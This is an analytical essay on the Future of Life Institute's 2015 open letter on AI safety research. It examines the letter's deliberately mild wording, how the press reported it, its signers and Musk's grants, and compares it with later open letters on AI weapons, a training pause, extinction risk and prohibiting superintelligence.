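Musk saw a different danger in getting everyone to agree. On 27 December 2014, a week before the conference, he told Tegmark by phone, "I don't think this is gonna work". He feared that a research programme on AI safety would create a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers could carry on while only claiming to care about safety.

Tegmark says only that he and Musk talked at length about the huge benefits of making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it. After the call dropped, Musk emailed that he would give $5 million over three years, then suggested making it $10 million. He did not explain in the email what had changed his mind.

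Tegmark's reply was a good reason to fund the programme, since very few people were working on AI safety and government agencies had given it essentially no support. But it did not quite answer Musk, who had asked what careless developers would do once such a programme existed. A company can still point to safety research while ignoring its results, however much of it there is. FLI could require grant recipients to do some work for their money, but it had no similar way to make the letter's signers act. Musk's worry about lip service therefore applies even more strongly to the letter than to the programme.

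In later remarks to Discover, Toby Walsh expressed something close to the false security that Musk had in mind. Walsh had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away, and he concluded that the problem did not need immediate attention. He agreed with Musk that government needed to get involved, but he was "not too worried" about superintelligence because a healthy research community was already working on it, and he expected those researchers to work out the necessary safeguards in time.

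## Did the mild wording win signatures and control how the letter was read?

People who rejected the popular fear of AI signed the letter, and at least one of them, Oren Etzioni, could hardly have signed a text that expressed that fear. The mild wording had much less effect on how people read the letter. Within days, reporters described it as a pledge to rein in AI research and a plan to protect mankind from machines. Much of the alarm in their articles came from what Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had said in 2014, and from FLI's account of its mission.

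### How many people signed

On Sunday 11 January 2015, the day the letter was released, CSER reported over 70 signers. About 80 people had attended the San Juan conference and almost all of them had signed, so most of these first signatures probably came from attendees. The next day, The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) counted more than 150 signers, and the news agency AFP reported "hundreds".

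The later totals differ, probably because they come from different dates. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the Future of Life Institute's letter in its winter 2015 issue, the editor gave the total at press time as nearly 7,000. The priorities article in the same issue gives over 8,000, presumably from a newer count. The institute's page for the letter also has two totals, "over 8,000 people" in the text and 11,251 on a counter at the top. The figure in the text is probably an old total that nobody revised, since Tegmark was already using it in 2017 and the page now links to an institute declaration of March 2026. If so, the letter gained 7,000 or 8,000 signatures in about its first year and only 3,000 or 4,000 in the decade since.

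None of these figures is a count of AI researchers. The magazine's editor mentioned "many AAAI Fellows", but also signers who called themselves artists, filmmakers, students and health-care professionals. FLI required no qualifications to sign, as the student newspaper Calvin Chimes pointed out in *Letter calls for more research into artificial intelligence* (2015). Its volunteers removed prank names, but Tegmark does not describe any check on expertise.

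### Which skeptics signed

Who signed is better evidence than how many signed. Etzioni signed even though he thought the fear of superintelligence rested on a mistake about what intelligence is. Toby Walsh, who also signed, later said that the problem did not need immediate attention. Bart Selman was not very worried about an AI takeover either, but he had helped to organize the conference, so his signature doesn't show that the wording won him over. Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng, the best-known skeptics of the period, are not on FLI's list of prominent signatories, and FLI would probably have included them if they had signed.

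It is unclear when the outside skeptics signed. CSER's notice of 11 January lists three Google researchers but neither Geoffrey Hinton, who also worked at Google, nor Etzioni. Both men may well have signed after the release, although they appear near the top of a list that *AI Magazine*'s editor described as in order of signing. Bloomberg was calling Etzioni a signer by 4 February, so he may have seen the alarming headlines first and signed anyway.

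Nobody offered similar researchers a blunter letter for comparison, so the effect of the mild wording can't be measured. The number of signers grew at very different speeds while the text stayed the same, so other causes must have been at work. The first signers were at a resort with the organizers, who passed the letter around. Then Musk announced it to his 1.44 million Twitter followers, a figure from Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015). News coverage followed, and some of it recruited signers directly. In an article with "Letter of Warning" in its headline, Gizmodo's reporter mentioned having signed and gave readers a link to sign too. Anyone who followed that link may have wanted to sign a warning, so alarm could have produced some of the later signatures, and the total doesn't show how well the mild wording worked.

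### From "pitfalls" to a robot uprising

The message began to change on the first day, when Musk's tweet described the letter as a call for "AI safety research". This fairly summarized what FLI wanted, but added the word "safety" and left out the drafters' emphasis on benefits. Musk then retweeted a joke in which someone asks an AI whether there is a god and it replies, "There is now." The Verge's *Elon Musk and scientists agree* contrasted this with the "more measured" message from FLI. Latin Post changed the message more. It reported that Musk and Hawking, who were signers rather than authors, had "issued" the letter, and it turned a recommendation of research into a demand for safety measures "to be instituted".

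The technology site CNET went further on 12 January. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind, though he put it decades away. He wrote that the signers had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control, but the letter contains no pledge and does not ask anyone to coordinate anything. The letter's most alarmist word was "pitfalls", yet Tegmark recalls pictures of murderous terminators and another headline about Musk and Hawking's hopes of "Preventing Robot Uprising".

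The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, nearly reverses the letter's meaning, since the signers recommended more research and did not ask anyone to slow down. The article itself is better, reporting the consensus about steady progress, the hope of eradicating disease and poverty, and the concern that smart systems could put millions out of work. But it has a video of Hawking at the top and ends with his remarks from the previous month about the end of the human race.

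Popular Science attacked both outlets. It called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and complained that neither article quoted anyone who had helped to prepare the letter or its attachment. It argued that hurried reporters had copied from online documents and added old quotations from Musk and Hawking for drama. Its criticism of the BBC's headline is convincing. Its accusation that journalists lied is less so, because it mostly blames haste. The magazine was also not neutral. In its article *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, the author admitted to being perhaps "too dead-set on countering the growing hysteria".

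Tegmark acknowledges that many articles were sober. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was one of them. It quoted the letter's sentences on benefits at length and repeated none of the signers' earlier warnings, but it listed autonomous weapons, the liability of self-driving cars and "the prospect of losing control of AI systems" as concerns raised "in the letter". All three are in the attachment. FLI had kept the frightening material out of the text that people signed, but a careful reporter on a short deadline treated the two documents as one.

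A day later, The Star's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) changed the story's tone by putting a new introduction above AFP's text. The introduction began "Preventing a dystopian future" and said the scientists feared "a real threat to humanity". The letter's drafters could not have stopped an editor from adding this, whatever words they chose.

### The organizers' corrections

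Some of the organizers responded quickly. Selman told Popular Science that the press had misread the letter. He also compared studying superintelligence to physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. In Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh published an explanation that began with automated jobs, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and discussed human-level AI only near the end.

FLI did not correct anyone in its notices. Under its announcement of the letter, Galef listed CNET and the BBC as "sample media coverage", alongside the Popular Science article that had attacked them. In the newsletter of 1 February, Galef told readers that media outlets around the world had featured the letter, and named the same three. These lists may only have recorded the coverage, but FLI was evidently willing to publicize articles that had alarmed one of its founders, Viktoriya Krakovna.

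The organizers made a more considered attempt to control how the letter was read on 10 April 2015, when Stuart Russell, Eric Horvitz and Tegmark spent 28 minutes on the American radio program Science Friday. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, reported that all three emphasized how much agreement there was. Horvitz said that journalists had presented him as the optimist opposed to Bill Gates, who was worried about superintelligence, but that when the two met and talked at length, they found they both wanted people to pay attention to these issues. He blamed the supposed quarrel on "over-interpretation and amplifications of some words". He said the concerns were about "potential pitfalls", the letter's own phrase, and that he was still largely optimistic.

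Horvitz could describe his own conversation with Gates firsthand, but the panel was a poor test of agreement in the field because all three guests had served on the conference's organizing committee and signed the letter. A discussion with Brooks would have shown more about how widely the field agreed.

The broadcast did little to change even its own publicity. Science Friday's page for the segment opens with Musk, Gates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak naming AI as one of humanity's biggest existential risks, followed by the question "Will robots outpace humans in the future?" It also links to an office poll on what "freaks us out" about the rise of robots. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the columnist similarly introduced Tegmark as a man ringing "alarm bells", under a picture of a robot arm.

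Tegmark recalls that FLI first received fairly nuanced coverage, without killer-robot pictures, when it announced the 37 research teams that would share Musk's money and funds from another donor. He overstates the change, given the sober articles he noticed in January, but his explanation that reporters now had actual projects to describe is plausible. In January they had the letter's four general paragraphs, which they filled out with whatever else they could find.

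### Famous names, old quotations and FLI's mission

Reporters had two famous signatories, Musk and Hawking, and an institute with an alarming purpose to write about. FLI had put 35 people from AI ahead of the two men on its list of prominent signatories, but most news reports put Musk and Hawking first. The five reports below all name both men within their first two paragraphs, including Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*, which summarizes the letter fairly faithfully.

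| Report | Wording of the headline | Earlier warnings repeated | FLI's mission to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | "urge artificial intelligence safety focus" | None | Not mentioned |
| *Elon Musk and scientists agree* | "we need to make sure AI helps humanity" | Musk's, briefly | Not mentioned |
| BBC | "pledge to rein in AI research" | Hawking's, at length | Mentioned |
| Live Science | "Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over" | Hawking's and Musk's | Mentioned |
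| The Register | "must do what we want it to do" | Hawking's and Musk's | Mentioned |

The famous names probably explain much of the attention, but they cannot explain the differences in tone, because the calm reports mention them too. The more alarming headlines appear in articles with the old quotations and the description of FLI's mission. This is only a loose pattern in five articles, and FLI found hundreds. Editors who wanted a frightening headline could also have chosen frightening quotations to match, rather than the quotations prompting the headline.

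Outlets could mention FLI's mission without writing an alarming story, and the mild wording did reach journalists who were looking for it. The University of Washington described FLI as an organization concerned with existential risks, but led with its own two signers, Ryan Calo and Daniel Weld, and used the letter's words "robust" and "beneficial" in its headline. A university's press office has good reason, though, to make its professors sound sensible. The Register's reporter included everything alarming but still noticed that the letter was "considerably more upbeat" than Hawking and Musk.

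Even the letter's mild phrases could sound sinister beside names like Stephen Hawking's. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do" states an engineering requirement, but The Register put a version of it in its headline and added, "Don't enslave us". ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* kept the letter's mildest word for danger but linked it to Hawking, who had just warned of the end of the human race. Live Science misunderstood the phrase "neutral with respect to purpose" and told readers that AI research had so far focused on neutral purposes instead of beneficial ones, a mistake that plainer wording might have prevented.

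The names and mission FLI had chosen probably influenced the coverage more than the letter's wording did. Before releasing the letter, FLI had put Hawking, Musk and the actor Morgan Freeman on its scientific advisory board. The Register joked that Freeman's missing signature was suspicious. FLI's Twitter account was @FLIxrisk, after the usual abbreviation for existential risk.

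## Do later open letters show that mild wording was needed?

Later open letters suggest that mild wording helped with one subject, superintelligence, but they cannot show that it was necessary even there. AI researchers signed an alarming letter about weapons only six months after the 2015 letter, so strong language alone did not put them off. In 2023, hundreds of people in the field signed a sentence about human extinction, but AI was far more capable by then, and nobody knows whether the same people would have signed it in January 2015. The later texts also differ in how much action they call for, which seems to have mattered to some signers at least as much as how frightening the texts were.

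### The weapons letter of July 2015

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced another open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had helped to organize. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators. It described them as ideal for "subduing populations and selectively killing a particular ethnic group". It also called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", whereas in January FLI had not asked anyone to endorse a policy.

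AI researchers still signed the weapons letter. The next day, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 signers from AI and robotics and over 11,000 others. Fourteen of the signers were current or past presidents of the field's societies. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among 20,171 signers, and its list of notable names includes Demis Hassabis and Barbara Grosz, a former AAAI president. No such count of researchers exists for the January letter, so it is unclear which letter they preferred. But the signatures on the weapons letter suggest that frightening words were not enough to repel the field.

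Its alarm was easier to accept because the danger came from what people would do with machines, so a signer did not have to believe anything about machines with goals of their own. The signers also thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", which a roboticist could judge from experience. So even Walsh, a skeptic about superintelligence, could support the letter.

The weapons letter also appealed to the profession's interests. The signers wrote that most AI researchers did not want to build weapons or have others "tarnish their field" by doing so, since a public backlash might deprive society of AI's benefits. Oren Etzioni had taken offense on the field's behalf at warnings about superintelligence, but a warning about weapons helped to defend the field. So the researchers FLI was courting in 2014 probably objected to speculation about superintelligence, and to the slur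 on their work, more than to strong language itself.

### The Asilomar principles of 2017

FLI returned to superintelligence at its Asilomar conference in January 2017. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that the attendees settled on 23 principles, each with at least 90 per cent support. That threshold let slightly more than a tenth of the attendees block any principle, so it should have favored very mild wording.

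The 2017 Asilomar principles mostly kept the mild wording, but one of them, which Tegmark prints in *Life 3.0*, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks". Neither the 2015 letter nor its attachment had used the word "existential". The principle asks for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of such risks, so a skeptic who thinks the expected impact is tiny can agree to it and conclude that very little planning is necessary.

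Another principle drew an objection even though it contains no frightening words. It advises people to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus about them. Daniel Weld, who had signed the 2015 letter, told the institute that as a scientist he of course agreed. But he thought the principle seemed "to be implicitly saying" that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he considered that a distraction. He was much more worried about job loss, and about terrorists using AI to kill people, than about Skynet. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew a far more alarming conclusion from the same sentence. He thought researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that.

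Weld's reaction is good evidence that some researchers were very sensitive to hints of superintelligence, as the organizers believed. But Weld signed the principles anyway, as did Francesca Rossi, whom *AI Magazine* listed as one of the 2015 letter's ten authors. Weld's signature counts against the view that such hints would stop these researchers from signing. The 90 per cent figures describe only people who had accepted an invitation from FLI, and by 2017 many of them had known the institute for two years.

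### A pause and a sentence about extinction

Two statements from the spring of 2023 help distinguish how strongly signers warn from how much they ask for. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, the signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also called for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm, and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

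The pause letter echoes some of the 2015 letter's wording. The signers wanted AI systems to be "robust", and they looked forward to a time when "we reap the rewards". But "robust" is now one of eight adjectives, and it comes after "safe", a word the 2015 drafters had avoided.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

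Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that many of these leading figures had not signed the pause letter. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had criticized that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The magazine remarked that the new 22-word statement hardly has more nuance. But its request is much smaller, because it doesn't call on anyone in particular to act, and a "global priority" could mean a treaty, a research budget or a series of meetings. The head of an AI company could sign it and keep training larger models, which would have been dishonest after signing the pause letter.

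In 2023, then, the word "extinction" deterred people who run AI companies less than a demand that affected their work. This weakens the case that the 2015 letter had to be mild in both its request and its description of the danger. FLI might have kept its modest request for research and described the danger more plainly. The weapons letter complicates this comparison because it called for a ban, but few AI researchers were building weapons, so the ban would not have affected most of them.

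### How many of the 2015 signers accepted the word "extinction"?

*AI Magazine* named ten people as the 2015 letter's authors, and at least six of them signed the extinction statement: Russell, Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The other four, Tom Dietterich, Rossi, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, are not among the several hundred names that the Center for AI Safety displays first, though its full list is longer.

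The result is similar for a slightly larger group. *AI Magazine* listed the earliest signers of the Future of Life Institute's letter in order, and at least ten of the first sixteen also signed in 2023, including Hinton, Bengio, Peter Norvig and Guruduth Banavar. Etzioni is not on the displayed list. Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory when he signed in 2015, did not sign the extinction statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

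Horvitz and Selman are the most interesting names because they had chaired the skeptical AAAI panel. If FLI had asked Selman in January 2015 to sign a sentence about extinction, he would probably have refused, or at least asked for changes. His signature eight years later doesn't show that the mild wording of 2015 was unnecessary for him. He may have changed his mind since then, or he may have been able to accept such a sentence all along but no longer found it embarrassing to sign.

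The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement, wanted to reduce that embarrassment. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center said it hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. FLI had worked around the stigma of 2014 by leaving frightening words out of its letter. The center tried to remove the remaining stigma by printing the most frightening word, "extinction", above a list of eminent names. That approach needs eminent people who are willing to go first. The center had Hinton and Bengio at the top of its list, but FLI's founders knew few of the field's leaders when they started in 2014.

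### Why people signed a letter they disagreed with

In *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), found that many people sign statements they don't believe. This weakens the argument that mild wording is needed because people would otherwise refuse to sign. The students sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers of the pause letter with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, who ranged from retired academics to chief executives.

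Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signer, who asked to remain anonymous, hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a South African roboticist, said that a signer weighs up such a document and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

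They signed because they wanted someone to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, was content for the moratorium to fail as long as the public noticed the risks. Many were thinking of more immediate problems than extinction, such as misinformation, fraud and lost jobs. James Koppel, one of the few who worried most about extinction, thought even a 1 per cent chance of it would be reason enough not to build the systems.

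These interviews suggest that strong wording loses fewer signatures than one might expect. In the toy example with ten researchers, everyone who signed the strong text was very worried, but real signers of the pause letter included people who rejected most of it. A signature on a blunt text can therefore also be poor evidence of what the signer believes. However, the interviews leave out the people who read the pause letter and refused to sign it, and they are the ones who could say how many signatures its wording lost. Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote the paper for a course, acknowledge this bias. About three quarters of their emails led to no contribution.

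Vardi's case shows how little can be inferred from one person's signatures. He signed the 2015 letter, then the pause letter, and also the extinction statement. Yet on 28 April 2023 he told Struckman that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with the "clear and present danger". He did not say whether doomsday might come later. At least four other contributors to the study signed the extinction statement: Rosman, the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola of MIT and Alessandro Saffiotti of Örebro University. Their signatures are consistent with their interviews, because someone can call preventing extinction a priority without expecting extinction to happen.

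### Calls for prohibition in 2025 and 2026

In its next major statement on AI, FLI asked for much more but expressed no explicit alarm. The Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence in which the signers "call for a prohibition" on developing superintelligence. They want it to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The sentence does not mention extinction or any other harm. FLI put those in the surrounding material, where *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists concerns from lost jobs to human extinction.

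Signers disagreed about what they had asked for. One, writing in *Asia Times*, called the statement "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Russell told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers thought it might well cause human extinction. His reading rests on the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, while the *Asia Times* writer's reading rests on the verb. Even a demand for prohibition therefore left signers room to disagree about its meaning, as "robust and beneficial" had in the 2015 letter.

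The list of supporters had changed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but Hardin lists them alongside Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The announcement names Russell but none of the other nine people on *AI Magazine*'s list. DeepMind's three founders had signed the extinction statement, and FLI would surely have advertised their support if they had signed this one too. Their apparent absence fits the pattern of 2023, when leaders of AI companies endorsed a warning more readily than a restriction.

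The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures soon afterwards and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. FLI also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. By 2025, FLI was showing politicians that voters and public figures wanted to restrain the people who build AI, whom it had wanted to persuade in 2015.

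In March 2026 a similar coalition published a longer text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes a "race to replace" people in their jobs, relationships and decisions, and sets out 33 principles. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and demands off-switches, safety tests for chatbots and criminal penalties for some executives. It also criticizes "an influential fringe" that favors altering or replacing humanity. The organizers in San Juan, by contrast, had wanted a text that even someone with Richard Sutton's views could sign.

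The declaration's backers included faith groups, labor unions, conservative media voices and progressive advocacy groups, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Russell, Bengio and Vardi also signed. A text with 33 principles gives readers many chances to object, and at least one organization did. The Project Liberty Institute signed "in strong support of its animating vision" but added that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had similar reservations about the pause letter, though most readers never heard about those reservations.

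### Comparing the signatures

| Text | Danger named | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | More research | 11,251 |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | An arms race, terrorism and ethnic killing | A ban on some weapons | 34,378 |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | Planning and mitigation | At least 90% of attendees supported each principle |
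| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Loss of control of our civilization" | A six-month pause in training the largest systems | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | A "global priority" | More than 350 at release |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None in the sentence itself | A prohibition with conditions for lifting it | 134,015 |
| Pro-Human declaration, March 2026 | Replacement of people by machines | 33 principles, including the prohibition | Hundreds of organizations and individuals |

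Of the four FLI texts with a public counter, the mildest has the fewest signatures, so FLI did not need mild wording to collect many signatures. But most signers aren't AI researchers, whom the 2015 letter was meant to win over. Even for the weapons letter, AI researchers made up only about 15 per cent of signers when FLI counted them separately. The totals also depend on publicity and may not be accurate. Struckman and Kupiec credited the pause letter with over 50,000 signatures in its first two months, but FLI now shows fewer than 32,000.

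Progress in AI makes the comparison even harder. When Etzioni dismissed the fear of superintelligence in 2014, programs were failing school science tests. The 2023 pause letter described AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". A researcher whose attitude to alarming language had not changed could reasonably refuse to sign a warning in 2014 but agree to sign it in 2023. Concern has also spread inside the companies, as the laboratory employees' letter of 2026 shows.

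The 2015 letter may also have helped the later ones succeed. By 2023 researchers had spent eight years seeing respected colleagues sign statements about AI's risks, and FLI could write personally to hundreds of experts weeks before it published the pause letter. If the mild letter made people more willing to sign a blunt one later, the blunt letter's success doesn't show that FLI could have used blunt wording in 2015.

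### Which arguments AI researchers liked

A fair test would give similar researchers different wordings at the same time and compare their answers. The closest is a pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*. They randomly chose authors from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2021 and had them read or watch several introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

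Participants preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. They ranked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who had signed the 2015 letter as a PhD student, first, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and Russell. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came last, although people already worried about AI admired them. In written comments, participants repeatedly objected to a focus on existential risk or an "emphasis on fears". They wanted evidence, realism and the opinions of AI researchers.

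This supports much of what FLI did in 2014, when it got Russell and other AI researchers to lead, attached a list of technical problems and left the fears out of the letter. The people most worried about AI would have chosen the wrong essays for this audience, which suggests that FLI was wise not to trust its own members' taste.

The study is much weaker evidence about the effect of the wording. The introductions differed in author, length and argument as well as tone, and one reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped to see how much the ratings depended on their status. Participants rated how much they liked the introductions, but nobody measured whether they took the risk more seriously afterwards. Several readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts contain little about existential risk, and one observed that an article not about AI risk at all could have won.

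Gates's own talk also fits poorly with the idea that researchers cannot bear plain speech. It was entirely about alignment and existential risk, yet it tied for second place. Participants may have been polite because Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, though Gates thought they were happy to criticize. In a related project, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about such risks. According to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews*, 51 per cent said five or six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. These are self-reports with no comparison group, but they suggest that a direct conversation didn't make most of the researchers stop listening.

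### Gentle or blunt?

Readers of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* argued about whether to choose the material that researchers liked. One guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and "basically go on with their career unaffected", while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field of research, and might notice its results later. On this view, researchers approve of a gentle text because it leaves out the part that matters. The same objection applies to the 2015 letter, whose signers could agree to every word without reading why a machine might resist being switched off.

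Another reader defended the gentle approach, arguing that an uncontroversial text can start researchers thinking about a subject, and that they may then reach the worrying conclusions themselves or be more receptive to them a year later. This alarmed a third participant, who wanted people to choose arguments because they were true and thought that a technique for getting around resistance would work just as well for a false belief. The defender replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that drawing people's attention to a topic leaves them free to reject your opinion of it. The defender thought this more ethical than trying to push them to a conclusion all at once.

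The 2015 letter does fairly well by that standard. It contains no false reassurance about superintelligence, and a signer who opened the attachment could read the argument about loss of control. None of these readers had data on whether people who start with a gentle text later accept a blunter one. Selman's career is consistent with that pattern, since he went from the mild letter to a grant for studying superintelligence and then to the word "extinction". But eight years of progress in AI might have persuaded him without the letter.

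## What did the mild wording achieve, and what did it leave out?

The mild wording probably made it easier for respected researchers to associate themselves with AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reused it when giving out about $7 million for research. It did not bring in Elon Musk's donation, which he had promised before the letter became public. The wording also bound nobody, so a developer could sign the letter and carry on as before without breaking a promise.

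### Musk's donation

On 15 January 2015, four days after releasing the letter, FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted Musk's explanation that leading researchers in the field were "saying that AI safety is important". Musk added that he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which announced the first grants that July, FLI stated more definitely that seeing such "widespread agreement" had moved Musk to start the programme.

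The dates don't support this. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark says he and Musk first spoke a few weeks after Musk's tweet of 2 August 2014, and that Musk was already open to funding a research programme that they would announce in Puerto Rico. Musk offered the money in December and announced the gift in San Juan, before the letter was public and before most of its eventual signers had heard of it. He also had other reasons for giving. A notice from early 2015, *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, names Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as part of his motivation.

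The letter may have helped Musk in a smaller way, by letting him present his donation as support for expert opinion rather than a response to his own fear of AI. The donation may also have brought the letter more signatures. By 18 January, three days after the news of the donation, more than 4,000 people had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Nobody has published daily totals, so it is unclear how many of them learned of the letter through that news.

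### What the grants paid for

FLI took its grant criteria from the letter and its attachment. The call for proposals repeated the letter's line about systems doing what people want. About 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million. A panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 of them to share roughly $7 million over up to three years.

Musk's gift covered $6 million of this first round. Open Philanthropy, which had followed the process closely, contributed the remaining $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision and describes the round as the first "explicitly seeking to fund mainstream academic work on the subject".

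The wording allowed for varied projects. Tom Dietterich planned algorithms that would detect situations their designers had not foreseen, rule out unsafe actions first, and turn to people for help. Alex Aiken wanted to generate software for reasoning about probabilities, together with formal proofs that it was correct. Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, and Michael Webb studied the economic effects of AI. Seth Baum proposed to map the steps by which people might build a superintelligence, estimate how likely each step was, and calculate how much various precautions would help.

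The letter had not mentioned superintelligence, but the programme funded a good deal of work on it. Bostrom's new research centre received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that the grant was expected to make his institute the largest in the world working on responses to smarter-than-human machines. Many people had therefore lent their names to a campaign whose spending went beyond the text they signed.

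The breadth also confused some applicants, who complained that they could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. Open Philanthropy thought this was partly to be expected with such a new topic. A more serious weakness was the under-representation of deep learning among the winners, even though it was the most active area of AI and later produced large language models. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask why, but suspected that the application took too much work for the modest sums on offer. If so, different wording in the letter would not have kept them in.

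At least ten grant recipients appear in the San Juan group photograph, including Russell, Selman, Dietterich, Francesca Rossi and Bostrom, so their grants are poor evidence that the letter had won over anyone new. Manuela Veloso, a former president of the AAAI, is better evidence, because she is not in the photograph and took up the question of how AI systems could explain their decisions. But a researcher interested in that question might have applied for money from a new $7 million fund even if thousands of people had not signed the letter.

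### How researchers became comfortable

Tegmark believes AI safety became a normal subject for researchers in several steps, starting with the conference. He writes that many participants began to feel comfortable with the topic once they realized they belonged to "a growing community of peers". He then credits the letter, the grants, and two years of technical papers and workshops, most of them at ordinary AI conferences.

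He cites no before-and-after survey, so this is one organizer's impression. His best evidence is that AI researchers organized a growing share of the workshops with their own time and resources. FLI's grants can explain why people wrote papers on safety, but not why others organized meetings without a grant. By 2017 Moshe Vardi, who had received a small grant himself, was joking that the meetings had become boring, so FLI had clearly established a research field.

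Progress in AI would have changed some minds without the letter. Selman had noticed this effect before the letter existed, and in the two years after its release, DeepMind's program beat top players at Go. To isolate the letter's effect, someone would have had to question researchers who had neither gone to San Juan nor applied for a grant, and for whom the letter was mainly a list of respected names, but nobody seems to have done so.

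Conn reports that the conference and the letter inspired economists and business leaders to publish their own letter in 2015 on AI's effect on the economy, with specific policy suggestions. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led that effort, had been on the San Juan organizing committee, so he was already involved. But his letter shows that a more definite text could follow a vague one within months.

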